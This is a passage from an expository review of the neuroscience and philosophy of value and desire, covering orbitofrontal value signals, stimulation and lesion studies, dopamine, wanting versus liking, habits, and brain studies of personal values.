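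Asking people what things are worth before they choose doesn't solve it either. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) compared the values people stated beforehand with values that the researchers revised over the course of the choices. Activity in the vmPFC followed the revised values much better. When the researchers tested the stated values alone, the effect in the vmPFC was too weak to survive correction for the number of brain locations tested. People may rework their values as they choose, and the vmPFC may track the current version. But the revised values come partly from the choices, so the activity could also be following whatever led people to choose as they did.

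### Does value add up?

Hayden and Niv's arithmetical test compares the response to a pair of 0.1 ml signs with the response to a single 0.2 ml sign, and it would be harder to pass by accident. The pair has to be new, so that the animal can't have learned to treat it as a separate outcome. The response should also stay the same if the experimenter makes the animal prefer an option without changing its worth, such as by showing the option repeatedly. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run the test.

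The first part of the test works even if extra juice brings less and less satisfaction, because both offers come to 0.2 ml. But a neuron that tracked the expected volume of juice would also pass this part. To show that the neuron tracked value, the researchers would also need to find that it responded equally to amounts of different juices that the animal treated as equally valuable, as chosen value cells do.

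Cross and colleagues' experiment on single items and pairs, posted as a preprint in 2025, comes closest, although it used human brain scans instead of recordings from neurons. Participants bid up to $20 in the same kind of auction as in the 2023 meta-analysis. In the scanner, they chose between a sum of money and either an item or a pair. The sum was each participant's median bid for single items or for pairs, so that they would take the money about half the time.

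On average, the bid for a pair was 83 cents plus 73% of the combined bids for its two items, so two items worth $3 each would fetch about $5.21 together rather than $6. Pairs of the same item drew lower bids, which makes sense because a second phone charger is less useful than the first. A brain region that tracked value should therefore respond in line with the bid for the pair, not the sum of the two separate bids.

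The decoders that carried over between single items and pairs show that the two share a pattern of activity. In the vmPFC and OFC, decoders carried over in only one direction, but this asymmetry may not be meaningful, because the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between conditions in any region. They also found no region that encoded only single items or only pairs.

But the researchers scored the decoders by the correlation between predicted and actual bids, which doesn't depend on scale. If every prediction for a pair were half the actual bid, the correlation would still be perfect. The decoders could therefore succeed even if a dollar of value produced a smaller response for pairs than for single items.

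Other analyses suggest that it did. In the vmPFC, the medial OFC and another part of the medial prefrontal cortex, activity was less sensitive to value when people considered pairs. One explanation is that the brain adjusts to the range of values in each setting. If single items ran up to $10 and pairs up to $20, a $4 item would be 40% of the way up its scale and a $4 pair only 20%. Cross and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trial at random, so the adjustment must have happened at once rather than gradually over a block of similar trials.

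They can't say which form of adjustment the brain uses. Pairs were worth more on average, so some of the effect might come from a single scale that flattens at higher values. But they did test whether the vmPFC was just subtracting the sum of money on offer, and rescaled values fitted its activity better.

These results count against Hayden and Niv's suggestion that value signals are codes for the identity of particular options, because a decoder that had learned only identities would have had no basis for ranking pairs it wasn't trained on. They also count against a fixed common currency, as Cross and colleagues say. Attention could still explain the results, since people may attend more to a pair they want, just as they may to a single item. The experiment also needs repeating because it had only 14 participants.

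### Three things called subjective value

The dispute is unresolved, although much of the field proceeds as if it were over. In their review *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that current models consistently treat computing value as a prerequisite for choice, the assumption that Hayden and Niv asked researchers to stop taking for granted. Zheng, Ma and colleagues also warn that the concept of subjective value still has no settled boundaries.

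Zheng and colleagues distinguish three quantities that researchers call "subjective value". The first is the worth of a possible outcome, such as winning $10. The second is the worth of a whole option, which combines the worth of its outcomes with their probabilities. The third is the difference in worth between two options. Suppose a dollar is always worth one unit to Ruth. A ticket with a 50% chance of winning $10 then has an outcome worth 10 and is itself worth 5. If the alternative is a sure $3, the difference is 2.

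When the alternative is nothing, the difference is also 5, so the experiment can't show whether a neuron is tracking the ticket's value or the comparison. An experiment with a sure $3 as the alternative can, at least in principle. Some of the conflict over the OFC may come from comparing studies that measured different quantities. Offer value cells seem to track the second, while the neurons that Setogawa and colleagues found track the third. Whether brains normally work out the second quantity before the third is still an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the task, as it did for the models of choice.

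The recordings best fit the view that the brain computes values for the options at hand, on a scale that changes with the setting. Later work from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory supports this. According to WashU Medicine, neurons that tracked the value of grape juice later tracked the value of kiwi punch when the monkeys were offered a new pair of drinks, so there is "no such thing as a grape juice cell". If Ruth's brain works similarly, a neuron that tracks the value of pears while she is choosing fruit might track the value of a flat when she is choosing where to live. Her lasting preference for pears would then have to depend on something else, such as her memory of how they taste.

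## Stimulating, silencing and damaging the regions that track value

Neurons can track value without influencing what an animal chooses. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether neurons in the OFC influence choice in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*. Padoa-Schioppa, who supervised the work, said in an interview about it that values also matter for learning, attention and emotion, so a brain could compute them without basing its choices on them.

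An intervention can test this, but a region can be necessary for choice without encoding value. If Ruth wore a blindfold, she would choose fruit less consistently, even though her eyes don't encode value. An experiment is more informative if the value theory predicts which way choices will shift.

### Adding value with an electric current

An electrode excites all kinds of neurons near its tip, and in the OFC the neurons that track juice A are mixed with those that track juice B. A current should therefore make both juices seem better, and the two effects could cancel out.

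Ballesta and colleagues got round this by using the way these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose offers of juice A run from 0 to 4 units of value and offers of juice B from 0 to 8, so that, as in the earlier example, one unit adds 5 spikes per second for A but only 2.5 for B. If the current adds 2.5 spikes to both groups of cells, it has the same effect as adding half a unit of value to A and a whole unit to B, so the monkey should lean towards B. The general prediction is

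δρ = (δr / Δr) × (ΔV<sub>A</sub> − ΔV<sub>B</sub>) / u<sub>B</sub>

Here ρ is the exchange rate, in units of B per unit of A, and δρ is its change. The extra firing is δr, the full range of firing is Δr (20 spikes per second in the example), the two ranges of value are ΔV<sub>A</sub> and ΔV<sub>B</sub>, and u<sub>B</sub> is the value of one unit of B. If u<sub>B</sub> is 1, the change in the example is (2.5 / 20) × (4 − 8) = −0.5. A monkey that normally wanted 3 units of B for one unit of A would accept 2.5.

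Two monkeys chose between juices shown side by side, over 97 sessions. On about half the trials, a current of 50 microamps ran through an electrode for the second the offers were on the screen. Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range of offers, as predicted. Across sessions, the shift and the difference in ranges had a correlation of about 0.34, so the difference accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the shift, although some of the rest must be noise. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions back to back, leaving the electrode in place and changing only the amounts on offer, and the shift still tended to follow the ranges. The monkeys also decided faster with the current on, as they normally do when the chosen offer is better.

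This is a demanding test, because few side effects of a current would change direction when the experimenter changed the range of offers. But only the amounts of the two juices varied within a session, so the cells could have tracked the amount of each juice while another region computed its value. A wider range would then make each extra spike stand for more juice, and the current would cause the same bias. Other recordings suggest that OFC cells combine several features of an offer, which counts against this explanation, but the stimulation experiment doesn't rule it out.

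Stronger currents had a different effect. In another experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other. A current of 100 microamps or more during one offer biased them towards the other, as if it had interfered with their valuation of the juice on the screen. During the second offer, it also made their choices more variable. The monkeys could compare the offers only once they had seen both, so the current may have disrupted the comparison as well. However, a current this strong can affect nerve fibres that run past the electrode to other parts of the brain.

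Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps, in 91 sessions with two monkeys. The weak current made choices more variable when applied during the second offer but not during the first, and it didn't change the exchange rate between the juices. In one session, ignoring the order of the offers, the fitted curves imply that a monkey offered 10% more juice B than the amount that made it indifferent would choose B about 79% of the time without the current and 71% with it. The monkeys made no more errors than usual and responded just as quickly, so they had probably not lost interest in the task.

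The timing also counts against a theory, defended by Hayden, that the brain chooses between two options by deciding whether to accept or reject each in turn. If that were so, a disturbance during the first offer should also have affected choices. The extra variability depended unevenly on the current, appearing at 5 to 15 microamps and at about 125, but not at 25 or 50. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, but they call this speculation.

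Stimulation outside the OFC can also change choices. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports the effects of stimulating 56 sites in the ventral striatum of two monkeys while they decided whether to take the first object they saw. At some sites the current made them more likely to take it, and at others less likely. So biasing a choice by stimulating a region doesn't by itself show that the region computes value.

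### Rats that choose without the orbitofrontal cortex

If the OFC computes the values behind economic choices, switching it off should disrupt those choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested this in six rats. They used optogenetics, in which a virus makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein so that researchers can control them with a laser. The rats chose between different numbers of flavoured pellets, such as banana and bacon, by touching one of two screens.

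Silencing the medial OFC had no detectable effect on the rats' choices. The average exchange rate between pellets was 1.65 whether the laser was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. Their choices were no more variable, and their preferences across three kinds of pellet remained consistent. The same laboratory had already silenced the lateral OFC during this task and found no effect on choice.

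A negative result like this is convincing only if the silencing worked. One of the journal's reviewers thought testing had started two or three weeks after surgery, which might have been too soon for the neurons to make enough of the protein. The checks on the method had come much later. The journal rejected the paper. Gardner and colleagues appealed, explaining that the two or three weeks were only the recovery period, and that testing had begun seven or eight weeks after surgery and lasted about eight more. They also found no effect in the early, middle or late sessions. The editors accepted that the objection was based on a misunderstanding.

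The checks on the light's effect were fairly good. In brain slices from three of the rats, light reduced the neurons' firing. The other rats pressed a lever that required more and more presses for each pellet, and they usually gave up sooner when the laser was on. So the light had some effect in living animals, but this doesn't show that it shut the region down completely.

Two other laboratories found the opposite. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the lateral orbital area, the part of the mouse brain that seems to correspond to the monkey OFC. They used light to excite its inhibitory cells, a method that often shuts a region down more fully. In all seven mice, choices became more variable and the exchange rate between two drinks changed erratically from session to session. The light did not have these effects in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. The silencing might have disrupted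 smell, since the mice learned what was on offer from smells and the region lies close to areas that process them, but five of the seven had the protein only around the target area.

Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, used pictures instead of smells. Rats chose between pictures that signalled different amounts of blackcurrant and lemon water. Silencing the OFC in 12 rats made them less likely to choose the larger reward and disrupted their preferences between the flavours. Silencing part of the striatum in six others also impaired their choices but left those preferences intact. The researchers then showed the rats one picture at a time, with no choice to make. Even with the OFC silenced, the rats responded faster to pictures that signalled more water, so the OFC seems to have been necessary for choosing between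 rewards but not for remembering how large they were.

### A map of the task

The conflict may have arisen because the rats in Gardner's laboratory had so much practice that they no longer needed the OFC. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, argue that the OFC represents the structure of a task, which is a map of the situations, or states, an animal can be in and how one leads to another. Value is one of the things an animal can work out from the map.

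Suppose Ruth knows that the alley leads to the bakery and that the bakery sells buns. If she has just eaten three buns, she can work out that the alley isn't worth taking today, even though it always was before. If she relied only on values stored from past visits, she would still take it. On this theory, OFC damage should do the most harm when an animal has to work out a new value, and little harm when a stored one will do.

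Two further experiments fit this prediction. In one, the researchers fed rats one kind of pellet before the test. Silencing the lateral OFC abolished the meal's normal effect on the rats' choices but did not change their established preferences. In the other, the researchers offered pairs of familiar pellets that the rats had never had to choose between, and rats with a silenced OFC took longer to settle on a stable preference.

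Recordings also show that the OFC carries information other than value about the structure of a task. In one experiment, rats worked through two alternating sequences of odours. OFC neurons distinguished between the sequences even at points where the current odour and the reward were the same in both. In a human experiment by Schuck and colleagues, participants saw a face and a house superimposed and had to judge the age of one or the other, depending on what had happened on earlier trials. The rules created 16 possible task states, and a classifier could decode a participant's current state from OFC activity.

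A defender of the value theory can reply that the map exists only to help the OFC compute value. Zhou and colleagues answer that the OFC is also necessary for some learning about which reward is coming when the rewards are equally good. This is a strong reason to think that the region does more than compute value, but it doesn't show that the region never computes value. A map that includes how good each outcome is would produce many of the signals that Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory found.

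The task-structure theory also has problems. Barack describes experiments in which monkeys had to track which of two strategies was in force without any on-screen cue. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, also seem to represent task states, so the theory may not explain what is special about the OFC.

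Value theorists have to explain why monkeys with OFC damage can still learn which objects bring rewards. Padoa-Schioppa replies that the values animals use in learning may be unrelated to the values they use in choosing. If he is right, "value" is a less unified quantity than the common-currency hypothesis suggests. Barack thinks the two camps emphasise different findings because they disagree about whether the region computes a value or a state of the task from its inputs.

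The OFC may also have more than one function. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, by Murray and colleagues, reports an experiment on five monkeys that, like the earlier lesion studies, tested their choices after they had eaten their fill of one food. Barack explains that inactivating the back part of the central OFC before the meal impaired the monkeys' choices, but inactivating it after the meal did not. The front part showed the opposite pattern. The back part seems to be necessary for updating what a food is worth, and the front part for using the updated value to choose. One proposed compromise between the theories is that the OFC sets or updates the values of task states and other regions help to store the map.

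### People with damage to the vmPFC

Lesion studies in humans rely on damage from illness or injury. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with vmPFC damage had less consistent preferences than healthy people in simple choices that involved no risk. Nathalie Camille and colleagues reported in 2011 that people with similar damage were more likely to violate a consistency condition that anyone who maximises value must satisfy.

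For example, suppose Ruth takes two pears and two plums when she could have had one pear and four plums. The next day, she takes one pear and three plums when she could have had two of each. If she were maximising a fixed value, her first choice would mean that she values two of each at least as much as one pear and four plums, and her second that she values one pear and three plums at least as much as two of each. She would then have to value one pear and three plums at least as much as one pear and four plums, which makes no sense if she likes plums.

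Barack cites both studies as evidence that the OFC plays a causal role in human choices based on value. They suggest that this part of the brain helps people choose consistently, but they don't show how. Someone who had trouble comparing the options, or remembering what they would be like, could make the same mistakes with her values intact. Brain damage is also rarely confined to one region, and damage to the vmPFC can extend into the OFC. A reviewer of Gardner's study mentioned Fellows and Farah's result as a sign that the medial OFC matters mainly when people compare things for the first time, which would fit the task-structure theory.

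According to WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa thinks the circuit he studies in monkeys probably also underlies decisions about which career to follow or whom to marry. The stimulation experiments don't come close to testing this, because the monkeys made hundreds of choices between two juices in a session and got the juice almost at once. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the OFC could be especially important for a decision as unfamiliar as marriage. But Ruth would be using it to predict what life with someone would be like, and it wouldn't have to encode how much that person was worth to her.

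## Wanting, liking, habits and goals in the brain

When Ruth wants a bun, she expects it to be good, feels drawn to the bakery, goes in and enjoys eating it. Folk psychology attributes all of this to one desire. Neuroscientists have produced some of these responses without the others, mostly in rats, so it is no longer obvious which of them, if any, is the desire.

### Dopamine and surprise

Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that a small population of midbrain neurons releases into other parts of the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that these neurons seem to signal reward prediction errors, the δ in Ruth's trips to the bakery. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the pattern found in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the macaque experiments. The neurons fired faster when the monkey got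 an unexpected reward or saw a cue that predicted one. They didn't react to a fully expected reward, and they slowed down when an expected reward didn't arrive.

This signal can't be pleasure, because once Ruth knows the bakery well, the bun no longer produces an error, but she presumably still enjoys it. The signal now comes when she sees the bakery, at about the time she starts to want a bun, so its timing doesn't show whether dopamine teaches her what to expect or makes her want the bun.

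There is good evidence that dopamine drives learning. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a second cue is then added to the tone, the rat normally learns nothing about the second cue because it already expects the food. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the second cue.

But prediction errors about reward don't explain everything dopamine does. In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine builds up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though there should be no error. Theorists can explain this by assuming that value rises more and more steeply as the reward gets closer. Other findings are harder to explain as errors about reward. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and dopamine also supports learning about things that have no reward value. *Striatal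 dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* cites such findings as evidence that dopamine helps animals build a model of the world as well as learn what is good in it.

Another challenge concerns the learning rule. In the standard models, an animal learns a little from each pairing of cue and reward, so more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards, so total learning over an hour doesn't depend on the number of pairings. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the prediction-error theory substantially or to abandon it, but they still count the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

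### "Liking" without "wanting"

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think that dopamine makes animals want rewards but is not needed for enjoying them or for learning to like or dislike them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because they mean processes that can occur without conscious feeling. "Liking" is the brain's positive reaction to a reward, which typically produces conscious pleasure. "Wanting" is the process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, catch an animal's attention and attract the animal.

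Experimenters usually judge how much an animal values something by whether the animal chooses or works for it, which measures "wanting". To measure "liking" separately, Berridge and Robinson filmed rats' faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, but gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies also react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born.

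Researchers gave 28 rats a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Twelve of them never ate on their own during the experiment, although food was always available, so the researchers kept them alive by feeding them through a tube. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a main target of those neurons. But when the researchers ran sugar solution into their mouths, the 12 rats showed as many signs of pleasure as healthy rats did, and they showed more when the solution was stronger.

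These reactions might have been reflexes of the lower brain, in which case they would be little evidence of what the rest of the brain found pleasant. To test this, the researchers paired a new, pleasant taste with a drug that causes nausea. Healthy rats learn to react to such a taste with disgust, and this learning requires the forebrain. The rats without dopamine learned it too.

"Wanting" can also increase without "liking". Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat avidly, but Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that the rats don't react to food with more pleasure. If anything, they show more disgust.

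Together, the two results are strong evidence that the processes are separate. The main weakness is that dopamine loss also impairs movement, which could partly explain why the rats stopped eating. However, such rats can still walk, chew and swallow under some conditions. The results also concern food, and Ruth's wish for people to like her may not divide in the same way.

### A cue for salt

If wanting were only a memory of past rewards, an animal would never want something it had always found disgusting. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). A metal lever came out of the wall shortly before a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt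 lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies respond as if they were short of sodium, a state they had never been in. The next day, when the salt lever first appeared, without any salt, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no more interest than before in the other two levers. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

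A learner that relied on stored values would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it good. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model in which the brain adjusts the learned value to the body's current state. In simplified form, the reward term *r* becomes

r + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the current state. Suppose the salt has a learned value of −2. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the value stays at −2. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the value becomes +1.

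The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. The sugar lever didn't become more attractive, so κ must have risen only for salt, and something in the brain had to connect the salt lever with what the body lacked. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever reminded the rat of the taste of salt, and that the rat's brain re-evaluated this memory.

The experiment separates wanting from learned value but not from liking. More than 80% of the rats also showed signs of pleasure at the lever, and they reacted with pleasure to the salt water when it came later that day. The reward signal seems to depend on what the body needs. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats' dopamine neurons normally fire below their resting rate when the animals taste salt, but after sodium depletion the neurons respond to salt more strongly than they had to sugar.

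### Gambling on dopamine drugs

People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons, and doctors treat them with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it (dopamine agonists). In 2000 doctors first reported that some patients on dopamine treatment had started to gamble compulsively. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives rates of pathological gambling of 1.7 to 6.1% in people with Parkinson's, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9 to 2.5% in the general public.

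*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found pathological gambling in 4.2% of patients, compulsive shopping in 15.1% and binge eating in 23.2%. About 45% had at least one problem of this kind. These problems were all more common in patients taking dopamine agonists than in those who had never taken them.

The patients' characters don't easily explain this, because doctors generally describe people with Parkinson's as cautious and rigid. But the survey didn't assign the drugs at random, so the patients who took agonists may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have fallen ill younger, which is itself a risk factor for gambling. Most patients on these drugs also don't gamble compulsively.

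The pattern fits the idea that dopamine increases wanting, but these rates don't show whether the gamblers enjoyed gambling more than before. The drugs might also have weakened the drop in dopamine that normally follows a disappointment, so patients learned less from their losses. Either way, it seems a drug can give someone a strong desire that he doesn't endorse and didn't have the year before.

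### Spoiling the outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal or only repeating a movement. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test to tell the difference, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. They then give the rat access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

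The last detail matters because a rat that received a pellet could discover that it no longer wanted it and learn to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat will press less only if it knows that pressing used to produce them and takes into account that it no longer wants them. This is nearly Churchland's law about desire and action, with pellets as the thing wanted and pressing as the way to get them.

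Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press less when researchers have made the food unappealing than when they still want it. After long training, they tend to keep pressing even for the unappealing food. Researchers call this a habit and explain that repetition ties the action directly to the surroundings, so that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it.

Damage to certain parts of the brain can produce the same change without long training. Henry Yin, Bernard Balleine and colleagues found that rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the upper striatum, kept pressing for a spoiled reward when healthy rats pressed less. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, in the rat's frontal lobe, has a similar effect if it occurs before training. Damage to the outer part of the upper striatum makes heavily trained rats sensitive to the outcome again.

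Human brain scans fit this division fairly well. De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which people did better on a related test if their vmPFC had stronger connections with the caudate, which roughly corresponds to the rat's inner striatum. They did worse if an area that prepares movements had stronger connections with the back of the putamen, which corresponds to the outer striatum. But these are correlations, so they don't show that either pathway controls the behaviour.

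People adjust to spoiled outcomes as moderately trained rats do, but researchers have found it much harder to show that practice turns people's actions into habits. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues compared 15 people who had practised a task for three days with 16 who had practised for one day. They reported that the three-day group kept responding more for a snack they had already eaten their fill of. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through practice, twice using Tricomi's task, and failed each time.

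In another experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students it could no longer give a shock. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist than students who had practised twice.

Human habits may take weeks or months to form. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports that repetition made responses feel more automatic to participants but didn't make them less sensitive to the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers may also mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they haven't made the outcome undesirable enough. For example, if Ruth goes back to the bakery after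 three buns, she may be going because she still wants another, rather than out of habit.

A second standard test, the degraded contingency test, changes what the action does, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) conclude that this test fails to detect habit induction in humans. So the evidence that people can act for goals is solid, but the evidence that practice turns those actions into habits comes mainly from rats, and even in rats it doesn't always replicate.

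### Desire as reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that desire is a single thing. Its three faces are action, pleasure and reward, and he thinks only reward is essential. In his view, desiring something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward. He uses "reward" to mean whatever triggers a certain kind of learning.

He and Nomy Arpaly give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. His partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he desires the smile or, more probably, the approval it expresses. On this view, Ruth wants people to like her if her brain is set up to treat signs of their affection as rewards. She has this desire even when she is asleep, because the desire is the way her reward system is organised, not its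 activity at any one moment.

The theory handles some cases better than the view that a desire is a disposition to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Schroeder can agree, as long as the sound of a radio doesn't act as a reward for the man. Schroeder can also say that a rat doesn't want food if it keeps pressing a lever for it but no longer finds it rewarding.

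But the learning signal follows the smile, so it can explain why Juan steps back next time but not what motivated him to step back this time. Schroeder can reply that the reward system also helps select current actions. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Schroeder has picked the wrong part of it. The system computes both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it can expect, and Pober identifies desire with the expectation.

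He imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs but tries them to be polite and loves them. If her brain was always set to treat them as a reward, Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she desired them before she had tasted one. Schroeder might answer that she had only desired tasty food, and has now discovered that frog legs are tasty. Pober's version avoids the problem because Marge didn't expect frog legs to be rewarding.

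The difference matters for addiction. On Pober's reading of the evidence, an addict's brain consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction and not a desire, so they think it can make the addict less responsible for taking the drug. Pober considers the faulty prediction part of what the addict desires.

The salt experiment is a problem for Pober if the expectation has to come from past rewards, because the rats had only learned that the lever led to something disgusting. His theory works only if the brain can work out a new expectation from the body's present needs. Schroeder's theory is compatible with the depleted rats desiring salt, since they would have found it rewarding, but it still has to explain why they went to the lever before they had tasted any while depleted.

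In a 2005 review of *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Leonard Katz also objects that Schroeder moves between two meanings of "reward". In everyday speech, a reward is something a person wants, so it seems natural that a theory of reward will also explain desire. In psychology, a reward is whatever strengthens behaviour, which can happen without foresight or awareness.

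Katz also objects that Schroeder makes hunger a desire for something other than food. Ruth wants food only when she needs it, so Schroeder says that she desires a stable internal state for its own sake, such as a certain level of blood sugar, and food only as a means to it. Katz replies that this is surely not all that a hungry child wants when she reaches for a roll. This objection seems right. The brain may use hunger to regulate blood sugar, but it doesn't follow that the child wants her blood sugar regulated.

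His third objection is that dopamine neurons signal more than reward. They also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and about 14% of them fire in response to unpleasant things. Later findings about dopamine signaling have strengthened this objection. If reward is only one of the things the dopamine system signals, it is harder to argue that neuroscience has found the one natural kind that "desire" refers to, even though Schroeder doesn't need every dopamine neuron to signal reward.

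### What is left of "want"

These experiments don't support the view that there are no desires. Something made the depleted rats approach the salt lever, something else made moderately trained rats stop pressing for food they no longer wanted, and researchers can change both by experiment. But the word "want" is ambiguous, because it covers both, along with the pleasure that usually comes with them.

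According to Pober, the philosopher Paul Griffiths thinks that scientists should drop a term if it was meant to name one natural kind but turns out to cover two. By that standard, neuroscientists might do better without "desire". But the word could remain useful in daily life, as "weed" is, since Ruth's friends can say that she wants a bun without knowing which process makes her go to the bakery.

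The evidence supports "goal" better than "want", because the outcome-devaluation test comes close to showing directly whether an animal is acting for a goal. But goals can't replace wants altogether. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats that lacked sodium often failed to perform an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt in their new state. In their own experiment, the lever attracted the rats before they had tasted salt in that state. In rats at least, a cue can sometimes become attractive before the animal's knowledge of what its actions achieve reflects the change.

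It is less clear what the test could reveal about a personal value. Suppose Ruth's honesty has usually earned her colleagues' trust, and she then moves to an office where she no longer cares whether anyone trusts her. If she kept telling the truth, the test would count her honesty as a habit. But she might have been telling the truth for its own sake all along, in which case the move would have spoiled an outcome that was never her reason for being honest.

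## Brain studies of moral and personal values

Ruth holds herself to a standard of honesty, often when she expects no reward, so a monkey's preference for grape juice is weak evidence about that value. Some researchers have therefore studied personal values more directly, usually by asking people what they value and scanning their brains.

### Ten values on a circle

Most of these researchers use Schwartz's model of ten values, which people in many cultures recognise but rank differently. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, describe the two dimensions that summarise the circle. One runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, and the other from conservation to openness to change.

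| Part of the circle | Values | What they emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status, control and personal success |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people one knows, of all people and of nature |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought, novelty and challenge |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Stability, restraint and respect for custom |

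Hedonism, the tenth value, lies between stimulation and achievement.

In *Generating value(s)*, Brosch, Coppin and colleagues (2011) used a questionnaire with 58 items, each followed by a short explanation, such as "social order (stability of society)". People rate each item from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). A person's score for a value is the average of their ratings for its items.

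Some people give higher ratings than others on such scales. Suppose Ruth and her brother both score 6 for benevolence, but her average across the whole questionnaire is 4 and his is 6, so benevolence stands out among her values but not among his. Chuang, Su and Goh (2020), in *Neural responses reveal associations between personal values and value-based decisions*, therefore subtracted each person's overall average from their scores, which would give Ruth a 2 for benevolence and her brother a 0.

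The questionnaire measures which descriptions people endorse. This is a reasonable way to study values if people know what they value, but they can be wrong about their own moral views.

### Stability and behaviour

If values are lasting standards, people should give similar answers when researchers ask again. In *The price of your soul* (2012), a study of values that people refused to sell, Berns, Bell and colleagues repeated their questions after 6 to 14 months. The 28 people who replied gave the same answer for 96.4% of the values they had refused to sell, and were less consistent about the others. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, also found that people's sacred values were stable after six months.

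These results cover only months, and some of the questions were extreme, such as whether one would kill an innocent person. We can't infer from them whether Ruth will care about tradition at 60 as much as she did at 20.

Values also predict some behaviour. According to Brosch and Sander, people who emphasise conservation more often observe traditional customs on religious holidays, and differences in values strongly predict how people vote. But they add that the links between values and behaviour are sometimes fairly weak. For example, many people say that protecting the environment matters to them but don't consistently act that way.

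Brosch and Sander also suggest how differences in values might arise. Some people may respond more strongly to rewards for themselves, because of their genes or their upbringing. They would then choose selfishly more often, notice that they do, and come to think of self-interest as one of their values. If so, a value could be heritable even if people inherit only a strong response to money and learn the rest.

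### Values and the reward system

In the 2011 study, Brosch and colleagues scanned 19 people while they divided money between themselves and a charity they had chosen. In the key trials, participants could give up one point so that the charity gained two. Each point was worth 0.60 Swiss francs. Participants accepted 41% of these offers on average, but some were far more generous than others. People who put more weight on self-interest gave less, and their ventral striatum responded more strongly when they received money.

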